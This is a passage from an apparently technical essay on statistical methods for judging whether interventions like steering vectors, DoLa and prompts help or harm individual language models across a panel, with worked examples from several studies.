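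Non-normal effects are not rare in medicine either. *The normality assumption on between-study random effects was questionable* tested Cochrane meta-analyses with yes-or-no outcomes and found significant departures from normality in 15.1% using odds ratios and 21.8% using risk differences. A change in accuracy measured in percentage points is the same kind of measure as a risk difference. Calibrated changes are the simplest remedy because they use τ to remove noise but take the shape of the distribution from the data.

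### Estimating τ from a few models

Choosing a different curve doesn't help much when the panel is small. For the five models with standard errors of 1.5 points, the estimate of τ was 3.9, but its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 12, even if the effects are normally distributed. If τ is about 2, a new model would probably respond within 4 points of the average, but if τ is about 12, it could gain or lose more than 20. The standard deviation of 8.7 points from the 23 models has a narrower interval, about 6.7 to 12.3.

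Small panels can also miss heterogeneity altogether. If the true τ is as large as the standard error of each model's change, a panel of five will give an estimate of zero about 26% of the time, compared with about 2.5% for a panel of 23. When the estimate is zero, the prediction interval is little wider than the confidence interval, and the two shares become 0% or 100%. Noisy results make this more likely. Padgett and colleagues found that when their estimates for individual countries were imprecise, the calculation could severely underestimate τ, giving values too small to match the visible differences between countries.

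*How likely is unmeasured confounding to explain meta-analysis-derived associations* calculated the share of meaningful effects only for meta-analyses with at least ten studies and enough heterogeneity. Many AI papers test five or six models and would not meet that minimum. When an estimate of τ looked too low, Padgett and colleagues referred readers to the forest plots, which show each country's own estimate and its margin of error.

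## The case for judging each model separately

An intervention works by changing something inside a model, and developers build their models differently. If a method relies on a mechanism that one model has and another lacks, its result on one is weak evidence about its result on the other, and a summary of the two may not describe either model accurately. On this view, testing 23 models amounts to running 23 separate experiments, and a report should give the result of each.

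The argument is strongest for steering, which alters a model's activations directly instead of its instructions.

### Three steering methods on up to 36 models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had tried these methods on a handful of models.

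The first method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and researchers can work out which word it would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. DoLa compares the final layer's probabilities with an earlier layer's and favours the words whose probability has grown most, on the assumption that the later layers add factual knowledge.

The other two methods are meant to replace the examples in a prompt. Models often do a task better after seeing a few examples of it, such as countries paired with their capitals. Researchers make a function vector by averaging the output of each of several selected attention heads (components that carry information between words) while the model reads such examples, then summing the averages. They add this vector to the model's activations when the prompt contains no examples. A task vector is the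 whole activation at one layer, copied from a prompt with examples and pasted over the activation in a prompt without them.

Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The MC2 score below, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of probability a model gives to the true answers out of all the answers listed.

| Model | MC2 without DoLa | MC2 with DoLa | Per-model change |
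|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.52 | +0.15 |
| Llama 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 | +0.11 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 | +0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.51 | −0.07 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 | −0.17 |

The pooled average change is (0.15 + 0.11 + 0.01 − 0.07 − 0.17) / 10 = +0.003. That is close to the change in the six models whose scores barely moved, but badly wrong for the other four. Counting three models as improved, two as worse and five as unchanged leaves out how large some of the changes were. The standard deviation of 0.087 doesn't describe the changes well either, because a normal curve with that spread would put about 9% of models within 0.01 of zero, whereas six of the ten were. Someone who runs Qwen 2 72B needs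 to know that its score fell from 0.63 to 0.46, and only the model's own row shows that.

For the two vector methods, Da Silva and colleagues measured how much of a model's five-example accuracy the vector could recover when the model was given no examples. The 11 tasks included antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. The table shows the share of model-task pairs that passed each threshold.

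| Method | At least 50% recovered | At least 90% recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% |

The 52% is probably too high. The search covered eight different numbers of attention heads and eight strengths at every layer, or 2,048 combinations for a 32-layer model, and each score came from only 50 word pairs. The best of so many noisy scores will be partly due to luck.

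The best settings found in the search can also differ widely between models. On the task of naming capitals, GPT-J came close to its best accuracy with a function vector built from 2 of its 448 heads. Mistral v0.3 7B needed 128 heads before the vector had any effect, and results kept improving up to 512. The default settings came from a study that had worked extensively with GPT-J. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, made function vectors more effective on average and task vectors less effective.

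### What differs inside the models

Da Silva and colleagues blame DoLa's failures on its assumption about late layers. When they tracked the probabilities of right and wrong answers through the layers, both jumped at the same point, so a comparison with an earlier layer would do little to separate them. But they describe the same pattern in Llama 7B and Pythia, the two models that DoLa helped most, so this cannot be the whole explanation. They also compared the models' layer and head counts, vocabulary sizes and other design features, and found no pattern that predicted failure. The effect varies between models, but these comparisons don't identify which design differences are responsible.

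All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Several studies from 2026 revisit steering on smaller panels, often with the same models, and show more clearly what varies between models. One difference is the steering strength each model needs. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), success rose and then fell as the researchers increased the strength, and for one method the useful range on Llama-3.2-3B was more than 20 times lower than on the other two models. A single strength applied to all three would be far too strong for Llama-3.2-3B or too weak for the others, and a table of results would make it look as if the method worked on some models and not on others.

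Two models can also improve for different reasons. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares a function vector with other vectors of equal size. In a Llama model, the function vector had an effect of 0.82 on a normalized scale, and the four comparison vectors had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the function vector had an effect of 0.54, but three of the comparison vectors had larger effects, between 0.61 and 0.67. A count of improved models would include both, although Qwen's improvement had little to do with the content of that particular vector.

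The same intervention can even have opposite side effects in different models. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), steering intended to reduce invented facts also shifted models' political views, from 25% to the right in one case to 28% to the left in another. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found both consistent and inconsistent side effects in the same three models. Steering against invented facts cut the success rate of harmful requests by 39 to 85 points in all three. Steering against sycophancy changed that rate only slightly, and the direction depended on the model and the safety test. So even for steering, the direction of an effect does not always need to be judged separately for each model. Separate judgments are most likely to be needed when the typical effect is small.

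### One model, several verdicts

Judging each model separately puts a lot of weight on each result, and the DoLa results show how easily a single result can change. The original DoLa study added up raw scores for the words in each answer without converting them to probabilities. The scores were all positive, so longer answers scored higher, and in TruthfulQA the longest answer is often a true one. When Da Silva and colleagues scored their own ten models this way, MC2 rose in eight of them, and the average gain across all ten was about 12 points. They then left DoLa out and added a constant to every raw score, and MC2 rose in all ten, which shows that the earlier gain came largely from a scoring flaw that affected every model.

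In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) followed the original study's evaluation protocol and found that DoLa raised MC2 by 8 to 16 points in all six of their main models. Mistral 7B rose from 48.0 to 56.3, whereas Da Silva and colleagues had found no change in it. The old scoring may explain some of the difference, but the choice of settings may explain more. Sakai and colleagues picked the layers with the best MC3, a stricter score, while Da Silva and colleagues picked settings by MC1, which considers only the top answer.

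DoLa's measured effect on OLMo 7B depends heavily on its settings and on which score is used. DoLa has a cut-off that excludes unlikely words. At the value Da Silva and colleagues selected for this model, MC2 stayed at 0.40. At a much stricter value, MC2 rose to 0.51, while MC1 and MC3 fell slightly.

The reported result for a single model can be uncertain. An appendix to *Steering off Course* lists different starting scores for three of the ten models. Using those scores raises the average change only from +0.003 to +0.011, but it turns Qwen 2 7B's loss of 0.07 into a gain of 0.01. The loss is probably correct, because the appendix's starting scores for that model match one set of its DoLa scores to four decimal places on all three measures, which suggests a copying error.

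A third test is closer to the pessimistic results. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tests 24 settings of a similar method on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers. Among settings that kept at least 97% of the correct answers, the best fixed only two to four more errors than the number of correct answers it lost.

### Prompts that help most models and harm one

Steering requires access to a model's activations, so these studies cover only open-weight models. Prompts can be tried on any model, and recent commercial models also respond differently from one another to the same prompt.

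In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants leave out medical information when a question sounds less educated. They wrote 60 low-risk health questions in 72 versions each, in English and Chinese. A language model scored every answer from 1 (least information lost) to 5 (most). They then repeated the test with a prompt, designed with medical experts, that told the assistant to keep the medical content the same whatever the user's style.

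| Model | Information loss without the prompt | Information loss with the prompt | Reduction in information loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.323 | 2.139 | +0.184 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.245 | 2.117 | +0.128 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.947 | 2.883 | +0.064 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.295 | 2.268 | +0.027 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.159 | 2.213 | −0.054 |

Information loss fell by 0.07 on average, and four of the five models improved. DeepSeek, which had initially lost the least information, was the only one to get worse. Its answers lost more information in 892 of the 4,320 cases and less in 683, with no change in the rest. Xu and colleagues suggest that the prompt's demands on structure may have conflicted with the way DeepSeek follows instructions, and they recommend validating such prompts on each model separately. DeepSeek's decline is small, and a test that treats 72 versions of one question as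 separate questions will make it look more certain than it is. Even so, Claude's improvement would not be a reason for a hospital using DeepSeek to adopt the prompt.

In a study of preference reasoning, the model that got worse lost much more. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models planning problems with some information missing. For example, if the same apartment is best whatever an unstated preference is, the model should choose it without asking. On 1,080 of these problems, the researchers compared models' decisions when writing their own answers with their decisions when choosing from four candidate answers, one of them fully correct.

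| Model | Accuracy when writing an answer (%) | Accuracy when choosing from four (%) | Per-model change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 94.72 | 97.59 | +2.87 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 95.56 | 96.76 | +1.20 |
| Claude-5-Sonnet | 90.56 | 83.43 | −7.13 |

Two of the three models improved, but the average change was −1.0. The opposite happened with Devil's Advocate on MMLU, where the average rose but most models got worse. Claude made nearly twice as many needless interventions, including questions, when it had candidates to choose from.

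When Li and colleagues specified exactly what an answer had to contain, accuracy rose in all three models, and Claude gained the most, at 4.8 points. Claude therefore did not simply react badly to changes in a prompt, and a model's response to one intervention would have been a poor guide to its response to the other.

### Testing whether two models differ

Separate verdicts invite a common mistake. Suppose an intervention raises model A's accuracy by 5 points and model B's by 3, and each change has a standard error of 2 points. A's gain is statistically significant and B's is not, so a report might conclude that the intervention works on A but not on B. But the gains differ by only 2 points, and the difference has its own standard error:

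SE of the difference = √(s_A² + s_B²) = √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 points

The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.5 to +7.5, so the data do not show that the models respond differently at all.

The mistake is easy to make because significance depends partly on luck. If an intervention has the same effect on two models, and each test has a 50% chance of detecting it, exactly one of the two results will be significant half the time. Even with an 80% chance of detection, this will happen 32% of the time.

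The formula assumes that the errors in the two changes are independent. When both models answer the same questions, it is better to compute the difference between their changes within each random redraw of the questions, so that luck in the choice of questions affects both models together.

In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) ran this test on three models. Each model predicted how 340 people had answered two survey questions about vaccines, using facts such as their age, income and party. One change they tested was replacing a casual prompt with a formal one that resembled a survey record. They measured agreement between the predictions and people's actual answers with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

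On the question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, the formal prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's kappa by 0.078, with an interval of 0.032 to 0.125, while Gemini 3 Flash's gain was not distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two gains, 0.039, was also indistinguishable from zero, so these results do not establish that the prompt helps Claude more than Gemini. As Huang and Lee point out, they do not show that the gains were equal either.

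They found a real difference between models on another outcome, the distance between the predicted spread of answers and the true one. The formal prompt reduced this distance by 0.074 in GPT-5.4-mini and 0.088 in Gemini, but increased it by 0.038 in Claude. Claude's change differed from GPT's by 0.112 (interval 0.041 to 0.194) and from Gemini's by 0.126 (0.032 to 0.215). Both differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests, but Claude's own increase narrowly did not. The evidence that Claude responded differently was therefore stronger than the evidence that the prompt made Claude worse.

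The same kind of test supports judging Claude separately in the preference study, where its change was 8.3 points lower than Gemini's. If the 1,080 problems are treated as independent, this difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points and a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 12 points, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

### False alarms

One objection to judging each model separately is that more tests produce more false positives. If an intervention had no effect on any of 23 models and researchers tested each at the usual 5% level, they would have a 69% chance of at least one false positive, assuming independent errors. Comparing every pair of models would take 253 tests and produce about 13 false differences on average.

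Researchers can correct for the number of tests, but they will then miss some real effects. In the survey study, 10 of 24 changes in kappa had intervals that excluded zero. Seven remained significant after a correction that limits the share of false discoveries, and five after a stricter one. Yet 23 of the 24 changes were positive, a consistency that someone who looked only at those five would miss. Separate tests are therefore a poor replacement for a count of positive changes when the question is whether most models improved.

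The objection has less force for someone who chose a model before seeing any results. A company that already uses DeepSeek needs only the DeepSeek result from the MIRA data, and the presence of four other models does not make that result less reliable. The objection has more force for a reader who scans a table for the exception and then tries to explain it. The best remedy in that case is to test the exceptional model again. Huang and Lee wrote two more versions of their formal prompt, and Claude's predicted distribution moved away from the true one under all three. But all three versions used the same 340 people, so this is better evidence against an accident of wording than against an accident of sampling.

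### The next model

The other objection is that separate results don't help predict how an intervention will affect an untested model. When effects vary widely, as a prediction interval would show, an average doesn't help much either. If the intervention is a prompt, researchers can test the new model directly by running it on the same questions with and without the prompt.

Results from other models can still help researchers decide what to test. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the behaviours that were easy to steer in a Llama 2 model also tended to be easy to steer in a Qwen model, which suggests that success depended more on the behaviour than on the model. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) repeats one steering procedure on six models. In all six, the effect of the learned direction was at least 4 points larger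 than that of the control directions.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested a simpler kind of function vector on 12 tasks in six models. With the best settings found by search, adding the vector almost never lowered average accuracy on a task, but the size of the benefit was much less consistent across models. When the task was to name the category a word belongs to, accuracy with the vector was 8.5% in the base version of Llama and 90.2% in the base version of Gemma. The vectors worked best on tasks that the unmodified model could already do fairly well, so a quick test of that model would give some warning of failure.

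A more direct check comes from Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They made each steering vector by subtracting a model's average activation for unwanted answers from its average for wanted ones, then calculated

signal-to-noise ratio = (length of the steering vector)² / (variance within wanted answers + variance within unwanted answers)

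The ratio is high when the two groups of activations are far apart and tightly clustered. Across six models and 38 datasets, it correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the model responded to steering, and the correlation within each model was between 0.69 and 0.82. Anyone with access to a new model's activations can calculate the ratio before steering the model. However, the evidence covers only one steering method and multiple-choice questions, and the ratio predicts the strength of the intended effect but not harm to other abilities.

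A result for one model can also go out of date. When Huang and Lee reran their prompts one to two months later, the formal prompt's effect on GPT-5.4-mini's kappa had grown from 0.057 to 0.125. They could not tell whether the company had updated the model or the runs had varied, so results for models served over the internet should include the test date along with the model's name.

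## Whether a model that scores worse was really harmed

A model can score worse under an intervention because the intervention harmed it or because the test happened to include questions that went badly. The peer-pressure study's counts of models that scored worse may include both cases. The first step in telling them apart is to check the margin of error on each model's change in score.

### The chance of a wrong sign

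Let δ be the true effect on a model, meaning the change it would show on an unlimited supply of similar questions, and let s be the standard error of the measured change. If the errors are roughly normal, the measured change is below zero with probability

P(looks worse) = Φ(−δ / s)

where Φ is the standard normal probability used earlier. A model with no true effect looks worse half the time. A model whose true gain equals one standard error looks worse 16% of the time, and one with a gain of two standard errors about 2% of the time.

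When answers are simply right or wrong, the standard error depends on how many of them flip. Let g be the share of questions that the model gets wrong without the intervention and right with it, and let l be the share that go the other way. Each question contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the change, so the average is g − l and the variance is g + l − (g − l)². With n questions,

s = √{[g + l − (g − l)²] / n}

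This is Miller's paired standard error for right-or-wrong scores. Two models with the same net change can have very different standard errors. For example, 4% gained and 0% lost gives the same net change as 14% gained and 10% lost, but a much smaller standard error.

Hussain and Nielbo published net changes but not how many answers flipped in each direction, so the next table assumes that 15% of answers flip under a mitigation. The question counts are estimates based on the models' average accuracy when answering alone.

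| Dataset | Questions per model | Standard error (points) | Looks worse if true gain is 1 point | If 2 points | If 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SimpleQA | 400 | 1.9 | 30% | 15% | 2% |
| GPQA | 160 | 3.1 | 37% | 26% | 10% |

Question Distillation raised Resistance on GPQA by 3.9 points on average, but four of the 23 models scored worse. If it had truly raised every model by exactly 3.9 points, each would still have had about a 10% chance of scoring worse, and about two models would be expected to do so. Four or more would score worse about 21% of the time if the errors were independent. These estimates assume that 15% of answers flip. The expected number of models scoring worse would be 0.3 if 5% of answers flipped and about four if 30% did.

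So four models could have scored worse without any being harmed, but the spread of the changes suggests that some were. The confidence interval for this average implies a standard deviation of about 5.6 points across models, more than a standard error of 3.1 points would produce. Removing the sampling error leaves about 4.7 points of real variation. If the true effects are normally distributed with that spread, about five of the 23 would be below zero. Some of the four models were probably harmed, but we can't tell which from the data.

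Noise explains the results for Empowered Persona much less well. Five models scored worse on GPQA with it, although the average gain was 8.0 points. If every model had truly gained 8 points, the chance of five or more scoring worse would be less than one in a thousand, even if 30% of answers flipped. Some models must have gained far less than the average, but they did not necessarily get worse. On MMLU, the standard errors are so small that the choice of questions is unlikely to explain even a 1-point loss. Most of the 14 MMLU declines under Devil's Advocate are therefore either real or tiny.

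### False reversals in three studies

A simulation in *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) shows how often noise alone reverses a sign. Xun trained small language models to predict how changing one variable affects another in artificial worlds, then tested them on worlds where the true effect was always positive. Each test supplied four noisy records of what happened when someone set the first variable to a given value. Even a perfect predictor, which fitted the best straight line to those records, would have got the direction wrong in 26% of worlds. Averaging over eight independent sets of records cut this to 9%. If the effect were equally strong in every world, the formula above would give about 3%, so the remaining errors probably come from worlds where the effect is weak.

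Xun then used the 9% as the rate of reversals expected from noise alone, which should produce four or five in 50 worlds. A model that had seen only records of deliberate changes reversed four, which is no evidence of a fault. A model that had also seen misleading correlations reversed 19, and noise would produce that many less than once in ten million tries. The same comparison works for a panel of language models. Researchers first estimate how many models would score worse through noise alone, and only an excess over that number is evidence of harm.

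In *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair*, Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues (2026) asked six small open-weight models to rewrite the styling of live websites so that people with disabilities could use them more easily. One model never produced usable output. The other five made 50 attempts on ten sites that were already accessible, of which 14 improved accessibility, 14 reduced it and 22 made no net change.

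| Model | Improved sites | Worsened sites | Sign test p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 5 | 3 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 | 3 | 0.63 |
| Code Llama 13B | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 2 | 6 | 0.29 |

Qwen's apparent repair of pages and Phi-4's apparent damage to them could both be due to chance. An exact test of the difference between the two gives a p-value of about 0.10, even though they are the most different pair of the ten. With ten sites per model, an effect had to be very large, about one standard deviation, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Wanscher and colleagues also recorded one attempt per model and site, and acknowledge that another attempt could have reversed individual results.

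Gains and losses can also offset each other within a single model. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) tested whether reminders help software agents that repeat failed commands or persist with an unproductive approach. Three models each attempted 90 bugs, once without help and once with each of four kinds of assistance. Unusually, the paper reports both the bugs a model fixed only with help and those it fixed only without help. The table shows the results for the simplest reminders.

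| Model | Fixed without reminders | Newly fixed | No longer fixed | Fixed with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 38 | 3 | 2 | 39 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 28 | 5 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 35 | 7 | 5 | 37 |

All three models improved on net, but together they gained 15 fixes and lost 11. With two fewer new fixes, either of the first two models would have declined. On the 30 Java bugs, Qwen3.6-27B gained four fixes and lost three, keeping only one of its original four. Its net gain of one bug is 3.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.8. Yang and colleagues describe the overall results as consistent with no harm, which is fair for the totals. Without a second unassisted run, nobody can tell how many of the 11 lost fixes would have been lost without the reminders.

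### Repeated runs

Asking a model each question several times and averaging the scores reduces prediction noise, the variation between repeated answers. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. In that case, the variance of a score with K answers per question is (1 + 2/K) / 3 times the variance with one answer. Two answers cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

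Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to get stable answers with less computation. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across them. At temperature 0, it always gets a question right if that probability was above one half, and always gets it wrong if it was below. The scores no longer vary between runs, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Averaging many runs at the normal temperature would leave a total variance close to 1/12. Hussain and Nielbo's models already ran at temperature 0, so only more questions would reduce the error.

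How much this matters depends on what a tester means by harm. Wang points out that someone who cares only about a particular set of questions, such as a driving-theory test with a published list, can ignore the error that comes from choosing those questions. In that sense, a model that got two fewer answers right on GPQA at temperature 0 really did do worse on GPQA. Most users need to know whether the mitigation would harm the model on other science questions, which is harder to determine.

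### Margins and three-way verdicts

The margin discussed earlier, within which changes count as ties, sets aside trivial declines. Xun used one, labelling a predicted effect "flat" if its size was no more than 0.05, and otherwise a hit or a reversal. But a margin gives little protection against noise when the standard error is larger than the margin. On GPQA, where the standard error is 3.1 points, a 1-point margin would label an unaffected model as helped or harmed about three quarters of the time.

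Judging each model by its confidence interval takes the noise into account. The software described in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) calculates this interval as the average change plus or minus 1.96 paired standard errors. A model counts as helped if the whole interval is above zero, harmed if the whole interval is below zero, and unclear otherwise. Heller and Solari (2023), in *Simultaneous directional inference*, trace this kind of verdict to the statistician John Tukey. He argued that two treatments always differ in some decimal place, so researchers should ask whether they can tell the direction of the difference, and answer "up", "down" or "uncertain".

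A model whose result is "unclear" may still have been affected. A tester can say that an intervention makes no important difference to a model only if the whole interval lies within the margin. With a margin of 2 points, that is easy on MMLU but impossible on GPQA, where the interval is 12 points wide.

Three-way verdicts reduce false alarms but miss some real harm. A measured loss on GPQA has to reach about 6 points before the verdict is "harmed", so a model with a true loss of exactly 6 points would get that verdict only half the time. Anyone who reports that "no model was significantly harmed" should therefore also state how large a loss the test could have detected.

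### Correcting for many tests

Testing many models raises the chance of a false alarm. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% error rate by the number of models. The next table shows how far a model's score on each dataset would then have to drop to count as evidence of harm, again assuming that 15% of answers flip.

| Dataset | Loss needed for one model chosen in advance (points) | Loss needed when testing all 23 (points) |
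|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| SimpleQA | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| GPQA | 6.0 | 9.4 |

If Holm's procedure, described earlier, rejects "no effect" for a model and the direction is then read from the data, the verdict can be confident but have the wrong sign. Heller and Solari explain that, for independent tests with well-behaved distributions, Holm's procedure on ordinary two-sided p-values also limits this error. But tests of models that answer the same questions are not independent. The version that is valid under any dependence treats "not helped" and "not harmed" as separate hypotheses, which makes 46 hypotheses for 23 models. For the most extreme model, the threshold is a one-sided p-value of 0.0011 in both versions. For the least extreme model, the one-sided threshold is 0.025 in the ordinary version and 0.0021 in the safer one.

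Another approach allows some false verdicts as long as their expected share of all verdicts stays below a limit such as 5%. Heller and Solari compare the two kinds of correction on data from 56 schools that had tried a calendar with shorter, more frequent breaks. When they limited the chance of making even one error, they could conclude that pupils' achievement rose in eight schools and did not rise in one. When they limited the share of errors instead, they could conclude that it rose in 12 and did not rise in four. The looser correction suits a search for models worth retesting, while the stricter one is better for a published claim that a particular model was harmed.

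### Gail and Simon's test for a true reversal

Often the question is whether an intervention helps some models and harms others, whichever they are. *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) calls this a qualitative interaction, as opposed to a quantitative one, where effects differ in size but share a direction. Cochran's Q, the test of heterogeneity described earlier, cannot distinguish the two. Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test in 1985 that can. It has four steps:

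1. Divide each model's change by its standard error and square the result.
2. Add up these squares for the models that improved (Q⁺) and for those that got worse (Q⁻).
3. Take the smaller of the two sums, Q.
4. Calculate the p-value, where n is the number of models:

P = Σ C(n−1, h) / 2ⁿ⁻¹ × P(χ²ₕ > Q), summed over h from 1 to n − 1

χ²ₕ is a chi-squared variable, the sum of h squared standard normal variables. The formula comes from the no-reversal case that is hardest to rule out, in which one model has a huge gain and the intervention has no effect on the others. The estimate for each of the other n − 1 models is then equally likely to be above or below zero. If h of these estimates are below zero, Q⁻ is the sum of h squared normal errors. *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (2020) gives a geometric interpretation, in which the statistic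 measures how far the estimates are from the nearest set of effects without a reversal, with more weight on precise estimates.

Gail and Simon applied the test to 1,260 breast cancer patients, some of whom had received tamoxifen on top of two chemotherapy drugs. The table shows the difference in disease-free survival after three years, calculated from the figures that Heller and Solari reproduce. The receptor level measures how strongly a tumour responds to the hormone progesterone.

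| Patients | Difference with tamoxifen (points) | Standard error | Squared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, low receptor level | +16.3 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| 50 or over, low receptor level | −11.3 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| Under 50, high receptor level | −4.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 50 or over, high receptor level | −15.1 | 5.5 | 7.6 |

Q⁺ is 4.3 and Q⁻ is 10.9, so Q is 4.3 and the p-value is 0.088. Despite differences of +16 and −15 points, the evidence for a reversal falls short of the usual threshold because only one group supports the benefit. A newer test that Heller and Solari describe gives a p-value of 0.040 on slightly transformed versions of the same data. Researchers who want to claim a reversal should therefore choose their test before they see the results.

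We can apply the test to the five-model panel from the discussion of spread, where the changes were +8, +3, −1, −1 and −2, each with a standard error of 1.5 points. Cochran's Q gave strong evidence that those models responded differently. But Q⁺ is 32.4 and Q⁻ is only 2.7, which gives a p-value of 0.27. Although three of the five models scored worse, there is no good evidence that the intervention harmed any of them.

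Gail and Simon's test assumes independent estimates, so it has the same weakness as the sign test when models share questions. If the intervention has no effect on 22 models but the questions happen to make it look harmful, Q⁻ may add up the same bad luck 22 times. Kim (2026), in *Testing Sign Agreement*, provides tests that allow for correlated estimates and any fixed number of them. One version uses the strictest threshold required by any set of true effects without a reversal. A two-step version first uses the data to exclude implausible effects, which can lower the threshold when several estimates clearly point the same way. This is common with mitigations, where most models clearly gain and only a few are in doubt. Kim also shows that a bootstrap proposed for an earlier test rejects too often even in very large samples, so simply redrawing the questions and recalculating the statistic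 may have the same problem.

Whether a test detects harm also depends on the statistic it uses. In a panel of 23 models where only one got worse, Gail and Simon's sum of squares would need a loss of about 4.6 standard errors to detect the harm. One of Kim's alternatives uses only the largest gain and the largest loss, which suits a panel with one badly harmed model, while the sum of squares is better at detecting several mild losses.

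### Testing whether at least k models are helped

A reversal test shows only that at least one model was helped and at least one harmed. A partial-conjunction test gives a minimum number of models helped or harmed. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the test to language research for comparing programs on many datasets, and it works equally well for an intervention tried on many models.

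Start with a one-sided p-value for each model, small when the model clearly improved, and sort them from smallest to largest. To test whether the intervention helps at least u of the N models, discard the u − 1 smallest p-values and ask whether the rest contain evidence of at least one more improvement. The Bonferroni version is

p(u of N) = (N − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎

where p₍ᵤ₎ is the u-th smallest p-value. The reported number is the largest u for which this and every earlier result is at most 0.05. The chance of overstating the true number is then no more than 5%, whatever the dependence between models. Fisher's version combines all the remaining p-values instead of using only the smallest, which makes it more sensitive but requires independence.

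Dror and colleagues compared two programs that analyse sentence structure, Mate and Redshift, on seven kinds of text. Mate scored higher on all seven, with p-values of 0.005, 0.038, 0.082, 0.091, 0.097, 0.098 and 0.166, only two of which are below 0.05. The Bonferroni method supports the claim that Mate is better on at least one kind of text, since 7 × 0.005 is below 0.05 but 6 × 0.038 is not. Fisher's method supports the claim for at least five, because it combines the evidence from several weak results in the same direction.

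In their simulations of 100 datasets with no true differences, repeated 1,000 times, Fisher's method falsely detected at least one improvement 2% of the time when the datasets were independent and 23% of the time when many were correlated. The Bonferroni method stayed below 5% in both cases, while counting significant results gave a false positive at least 94% of the time. Models in a panel usually answer the same questions, which can make their results correlated, so the Bonferroni method is safer.

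Another example from Dror and colleagues shows why the p-values must come from one-sided tests for improvement. It compares two programs, Mimick and Char→Tag, that label each word's part of speech in 23 languages. Dror and colleagues report a difference in at least six languages by the Bonferroni method and at least 16 by Fisher's, but these counts combine wins for both programs. Mimick scored higher in only 13 languages. Of the six, it was ahead in Hungarian, Chinese and Czech and behind in Tamil, Basque and Indonesian. Redoing the Bonferroni calculation separately for each direction gives at least three languages in which Mimick is better and at least three in which it is worse. In a panel of models, the same mistake would make an intervention that helps three models and harms three appear to help six.

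To show that an intervention helps most of 23 models, we must show that it helps at least 12 of them (u ≥ 12). With the Bonferroni method, it would be enough for 12 models to gain 1.1 points each on MMLU, but on GPQA they would each need to gain nearly 9 points. This test supports a conclusion about the 23 models in the panel, while the sign test uses the same panel to support a conclusion about similar models in general, so a result can pass one test and fail the other.

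Heller and Solari's method gives both a lower and an upper limit on the number that benefited. In the schools data, the new calendar raised achievement in at least 10 and at most 53 of the 56 schools, with 95% confidence. The range is very wide, but the upper limit implies that at least three schools did not benefit.

### Floors and ceilings

A model that starts near the top or bottom of the scale cannot move equally far in both directions. On GPQA, DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat abandoned 97.6% of its correct answers when its peers unanimously gave a wrong one, so no mitigation could lower its Resistance by more than 2.4 points, and it will almost always count as improved or tied. On MMLU, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat starts near the top, so its Resistance can fall a long way but can barely rise. Wanscher and colleagues suspect a similar ceiling in their website study. Accessible sites had more working features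 to break, and edits made 28% of attempts on them worse, compared with 12% on sites with many faults (p = 0.08).

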